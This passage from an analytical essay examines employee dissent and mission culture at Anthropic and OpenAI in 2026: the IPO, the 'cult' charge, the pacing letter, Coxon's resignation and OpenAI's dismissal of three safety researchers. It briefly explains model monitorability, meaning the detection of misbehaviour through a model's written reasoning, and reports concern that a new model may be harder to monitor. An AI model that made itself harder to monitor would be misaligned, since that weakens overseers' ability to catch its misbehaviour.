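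Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. By the end of the month it was worth closer to $1 trillion. An investment platform quoted by 虎嗅网 estimated that the listing had given about 600 employees more than $100 million each in shares and created over 5,000 millionaires. The estimate is rough and the shares have since fallen, but it implies that nearly every employee had become wealthy, including those who had joined that year.

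Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares at the offer price, nearly $2 billion in all. Founders who have promised to give away most of their wealth will have to sell shares at some point, so the sales, which critics treated as hypocrisy, are not evidence either way until it is clear where the money goes. The founders also kept 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so outside shareholders can't outvote them on whether to delay a model.

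Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan, writing for *Fortune*, that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Some outsiders who had once been allies were harsher. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler knows the field, having co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, but he was reporting other people's opinions.

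A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to show a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Daniela Amodei had joked at the listing that many people called Anthropic weird, and she too stressed its "safety-first" culture.

Five interviews can't establish how 5,000 people feel. Long-serving staff at growing companies often think newcomers care less, and they are sometimes wrong. The Information reported that some early employees had expected a company of effective altruists, people who use evidence and reason to try to do the most good, and were surprised to meet so many driven researchers building powerful models. Vendrov's teammate had said much the same at lunch in 2022, when there was no prospect of a fortune.

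Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, citing competition and the lack of regulation. This change in policy is firmer evidence of strain than anyone's impression of the mood. 赵 reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors were going at full speed, which applies the mission argument to the company's own rules.

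In the same year that Anthropic withdrew its written promise to stop for safety, its interviewers were asking candidates to imagine that it had stopped. At the listing, Amodei said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He may be entirely sincere, but staff now had his word in place of a written rule. This was the reverse of Weber's routinisation, in which rules come to replace a leader's personal authority.

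### Testing the word "cult"

Critics now often call Anthropic a cult. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) accused the company of making pious claims about preventing an apocalypse while bringing one closer. The hiring manager's text shows that insiders use the word too, although the manager's phrase "a bit of" suggests a joke. An investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, and a former OpenAI executive remembered his safety team there as a kind of priesthood.

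Several investors complained that they had almost no influence over Amodei, and one fund manager wanted him to stop scaring everyone. When a director proposed publicity about AI's benefits for medicine, Amodei refused because he thought the issue was too serious. People who want a company to talk less about danger and more about profit may well find him fanatical for this, but the same behaviour would reassure an employee who feared that he had sold out.

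If "cult" means more than strong conviction, it implies a leader whom members can't contradict, beliefs that no evidence can change, and severe penalties for leaving. Carlsmith contradicted Anthropic's leaders in public before his first day. Amodei reversed his view on slowing down AI within a year. Former employees criticise the company under their own names, as Vendrov did and as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he resigned in September. Cults also tend to take their members' money, whereas Anthropic has made most of its staff rich and encouraged some of them to give the money to charity.

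Other evidence fits the word "cult" better, though "normative control" is still more accurate. The company screens recruits for belief, its leader preaches to employees twice a month, and The Information found few people who could name anyone outside his family and co-founders who influenced him. The *Post*'s sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, but their fear doesn't show that the company would have retaliated, and people who talk to reporters about ordinary employers often do the same.

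An employee who left in 2026 told the *Post* that staff thought of themselves as putting on capes to be "the responsible ones", and believed that because they were responsible, it was responsible for them to acquire more power. This worrying attitude gives employees who accept it a reason to want Anthropic to grow even when they doubt a particular decision, and since November most of them have also had a financial reason.

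## Public dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a public letter about the speed of their own work, and three Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest. OpenAI also dismissed three of its safety staff, for reasons the two sides dispute. The public criticism counts against the view that mission cultures silence objections. If they did, OpenAI and Anthropic should have had few objectors, most of them anonymous or already gone, because people who think they work for the responsible company have a reason to leave criticism to outsiders.

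### A letter the chief executive signed

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country dared to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown, so the headline of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is misleading.

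On its first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026), and the total later reached 1,171. The signers included Dario Amodei and at least four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. In an interview on the first day, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

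An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed, so the letter is weak evidence that staff can defy their leaders, though it does show that they can talk about slowing down. It would be stronger evidence if the staff had signed before the leaders, but the published list doesn't give the order. The word "pacing", at least, seems to have come from staff below the leadership. According to a later letter by three former OpenAI employees, one of them, Jasmine Wang, coined it.

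According to the same three sources, there were 394 OpenAI signers. OpenAI already had more than 3,000 staff in mid-2025, so the signers were at most about 13% of the company. The rest may have disagreed with the letter, thought letters useless, or never seen it. Still, there were far more signers than two years earlier, when only four current OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously.

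Some signers added comments that went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another company, wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government. He also valued the letter for creating "common knowledge", which the silent engineers lacked in the threshold model. People have common knowledge when they know something and know that the others know it.

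The letter was compatible with the companies' mission argument. Its signers accepted that a company cannot safely slow down alone, which is the companies' own reason for keeping pace, and asked governments to change that situation. An engineer could therefore sign the letter and keep training the next model without contradicting herself.

### What Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon's resignation was harder for the companies to welcome. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He left on 8 September, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's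 *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, quotes much of the rest. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but felt it had to win the race because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He also objected to a private company launching the final stage of AI development from its Slack, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

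Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under. He did not accuse either company of faking that work or report a particular act of wrongdoing. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Mills (2026) quotes his fear for the future, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", but he also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The word "whistleblower" in her headline is therefore a little strong. Cheung and Shultz had seen failed checks at Theranos, whereas Coxon was objecting to a strategy that Anthropic had published.

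He remarked to Mills in passing that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This carefully hedged remark may be his most useful testimony about the culture, because it is a first-hand description of an urgency narrative at work.

The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the talk of extinction by 2030 is absurd. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies were thinking. He also defended Coxon against false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

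Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Staff there have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. If he had stayed, he would have received his first shares in early November, days before the company's listing. He still had shares in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear, but he had criticised that company just as sharply. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't make him right about the danger. His short stay limits what he could know about Anthropic's decisions, but it also gave the company less time to shape his views.

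### Agreement from inside

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to do so.

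Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. At OpenAI, Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two members of the safety staff, speaking in a personal capacity, said the labs should slow down.

Hubinger's reply is the best evidence from these months against the claim that mission cultures silence people. He was in charge of the relevant work, used his own name, and wrote two months before his employer sold shares to the public. On 2 October, Axios still described the colleagues who had endorsed Coxon's concerns as working at Anthropic.

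The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the replies a preference cascade, the process Timur Kuran used to explain the revolutions of 1989. That seems only partly right. A cascade requires people to have hidden their views, but Amodei had published long essays on the dangers of AI, and hundreds of staff had signed the July letter. The replies also came from only a few named colleagues at a company of thousands. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was more unusual, since companies seldom let the head of a project say such things. Amodei gave some support to Coxon's charge that executives had been franker in private. The title of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* interview, broadcast that weekend, quotes him as saying of AI's risks that "for too long the industry lied".

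Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." It isn't clear that Coxon changed Amodei's mind. Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks earlier, and he may already have been writing the essay when Coxon resigned.

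### Agreeing and carrying on

Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but much less about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. paddo's conclusion that the chief executive's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too harsh, because Amodei had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment on the same day. But neither commitment addressed Coxon's objection to private companies making these decisions. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would still set its own pace while the evaluators watched.

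Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared that AI might kill everyone. Its leaders can therefore easily accept an employee's warning that the product might do so, although at most companies this would be the strongest possible reason to stop making it. The argument then moves to whether the company reduces or increases the danger.

Two people can agree about the danger and still reasonably make opposite choices about working at Anthropic. The figures that follow are invented, and neither Hubinger nor Coxon has published such estimates. Suppose Hubinger thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12% with Anthropic at the frontier and 15% without it. He should then stay, however frightened he is. If Coxon also thinks the chance is 12% with Anthropic there, but only 10% without it because its presence makes rivals hurry, he should leave. They would be disagreeing about a few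 percentage points that nobody knows how to measure. Even if Hubinger had the better estimate, Coxon could still reply that lowering a risk does not give a company the right to impose the remaining risk on everyone else.

Leaders who accept a criticism and carry on may be sincere, but the critic is left with nothing more to prove and the decision unchanged. If leaders said in advance what evidence would make them stop, anyone could check whether they did, and staff could more easily tell sincere acceptance from mere politeness. Anthropic had a written commitment of this kind but withdrew it in early 2026.

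### The dismissals at OpenAI

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on Thursday 1 October, and Axios covered them the next morning. OpenAI published its defence of them on Friday 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the *Journal* at first named nobody, then identified Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from anonymous sources. The three say they did not give the story to the press.

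OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe the acts (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

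The researchers' account comes from their posts on X and from a four-page letter, dated 8 October, that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter appears in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Sensitive part of the job | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the July break-in | How he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
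| Wang | Recruiting, which gave her access to an executive's email | Her access to that email | She asked the IT department to end it, and reported a sensitive email within minutes of opening it by accident |
| Balesni | Negotiating with other companies to keep AI models monitorable | Unclear | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

A model is monitorable if people can detect its misbehaviour, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September, The Information had reported that a new OpenAI model might be harder to monitor. The three deny leaking that story and say it damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies.

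The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Wang does not deny opening a sensitive email, and the letter concedes that policies for the METR investigation "were being developed in real time". They disagree about whether the three broke rules that existed at the time, and nobody can settle that without seeing the messages and the rules. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff, so OpenAI's silence about the details proves little. Balesni infers that the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", but the letter doesn't prove that motive.

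Their warning about the effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The technician at HiCo kept quiet although he knew of nobody who had lost a job for speaking up. OpenAI's staff now know of three dismissed colleagues who had worked closely with outsiders, and a guard walked one of them, Korbak, out of the building. Even if all three dismissals were justified, a cautious employee who has not heard the reasons would avoid METR.

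The three had left a week earlier, so they had few ways of knowing how their former colleagues felt. A better measure would be whether OpenAI's staff raised fewer concerns and spoke to outside evaluators less often in the following months, both of which the company could count.

The three remained attached to OpenAI. They called its mission central to their lives and urged colleagues to hold the company to it. They ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the line staff had posted in support of Altman in November 2023. They asked OpenAI to let auditors in as promised, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Under the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, they could have lost shares they had already earned for publishing such a letter.

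### Whose objections changed policy

The morning after the *Journal*'s story, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had been changing what their companies did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Anthropic's researchers had complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

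The researchers in Curi's report had no more formal right to decide than TechCo's staff, but some of them seem to have come close to having a veto. It is unclear how close they came, because part of the evidence is their own claim to credit. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash. The donation is the most convincing case of the researchers' influence, because it was a single decision that matched a specific complaint.

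The researchers have power because very few people can do their work, an exception Willmott had allowed for. Rivals have offered the most sought-after of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that loses several at once may fall behind. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

A recruiter, a lawyer or an engineer on the billing system may have the same doubts as a famous researcher, but the company could replace her within months. She may also have more to lose, particularly if her unvested shares are most of what she owns. She can benefit when a famous researcher objects first, because she is then no longer alone. But the researcher chooses what to object to, and with many job offers may not think to complain about how the company treats employees who have no other options.

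Expertise in safety may not give the same protection. Korbak had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy, and Balesni had been a founding member of a respected research group, yet the company dismissed both in the same week that Curi described researchers' extraordinary leverage. Perhaps a company tries hardest to keep the people who make its models more capable. Two dismissals with disputed causes can't establish that, but safety researchers at other labs will have noticed them.

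### Which objections people raised from inside

| What the objection disputed | Spoke and stayed | Resigned | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier*; two OpenAI safety staff who wanted the labs to slow down | Coxon, who suggested a temporary ban | Nobody |
| The safeguards | Hubinger, who said there was no plan yet for superintelligence | Coxon, who called safety work inadequate to the pressure | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, on auditors and monitoring |
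| The building itself | Nobody | Coxon, in part, who said private companies should not decide alone | Nobody |

The last column needs careful reading because the three published their letter after they had lost their jobs. The letter shows what they objected to, but OpenAI denies that they lost their jobs because of those objections. Coxon appears in every row, but even he only partly belongs in the third, because he didn't say that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

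Employees who stayed were free enough to say that AI might kill everyone, that the industry should be able to slow down, and that their employer had no adequate plan. None of them said publicly that their own company should stop. Joe Carlsmith had come close to saying so in 2025, but he was just joining Anthropic at the time.

Staff may be afraid to speak up, which would explain that gap. But the gap could also exist because people who think the work should stop rarely apply, fail the culture interview or leave, as Coxon did. Public statements cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an anonymous survey could, by asking staff whether their company should stop building more capable models and then whether they would say so in a team meeting. If hardly anyone answered yes to the first question, hiring and departures would explain most of the silence. If one in five did, and few of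 them would say so in front of colleagues, the company would have several hundred people whose objection its leaders had never heard.
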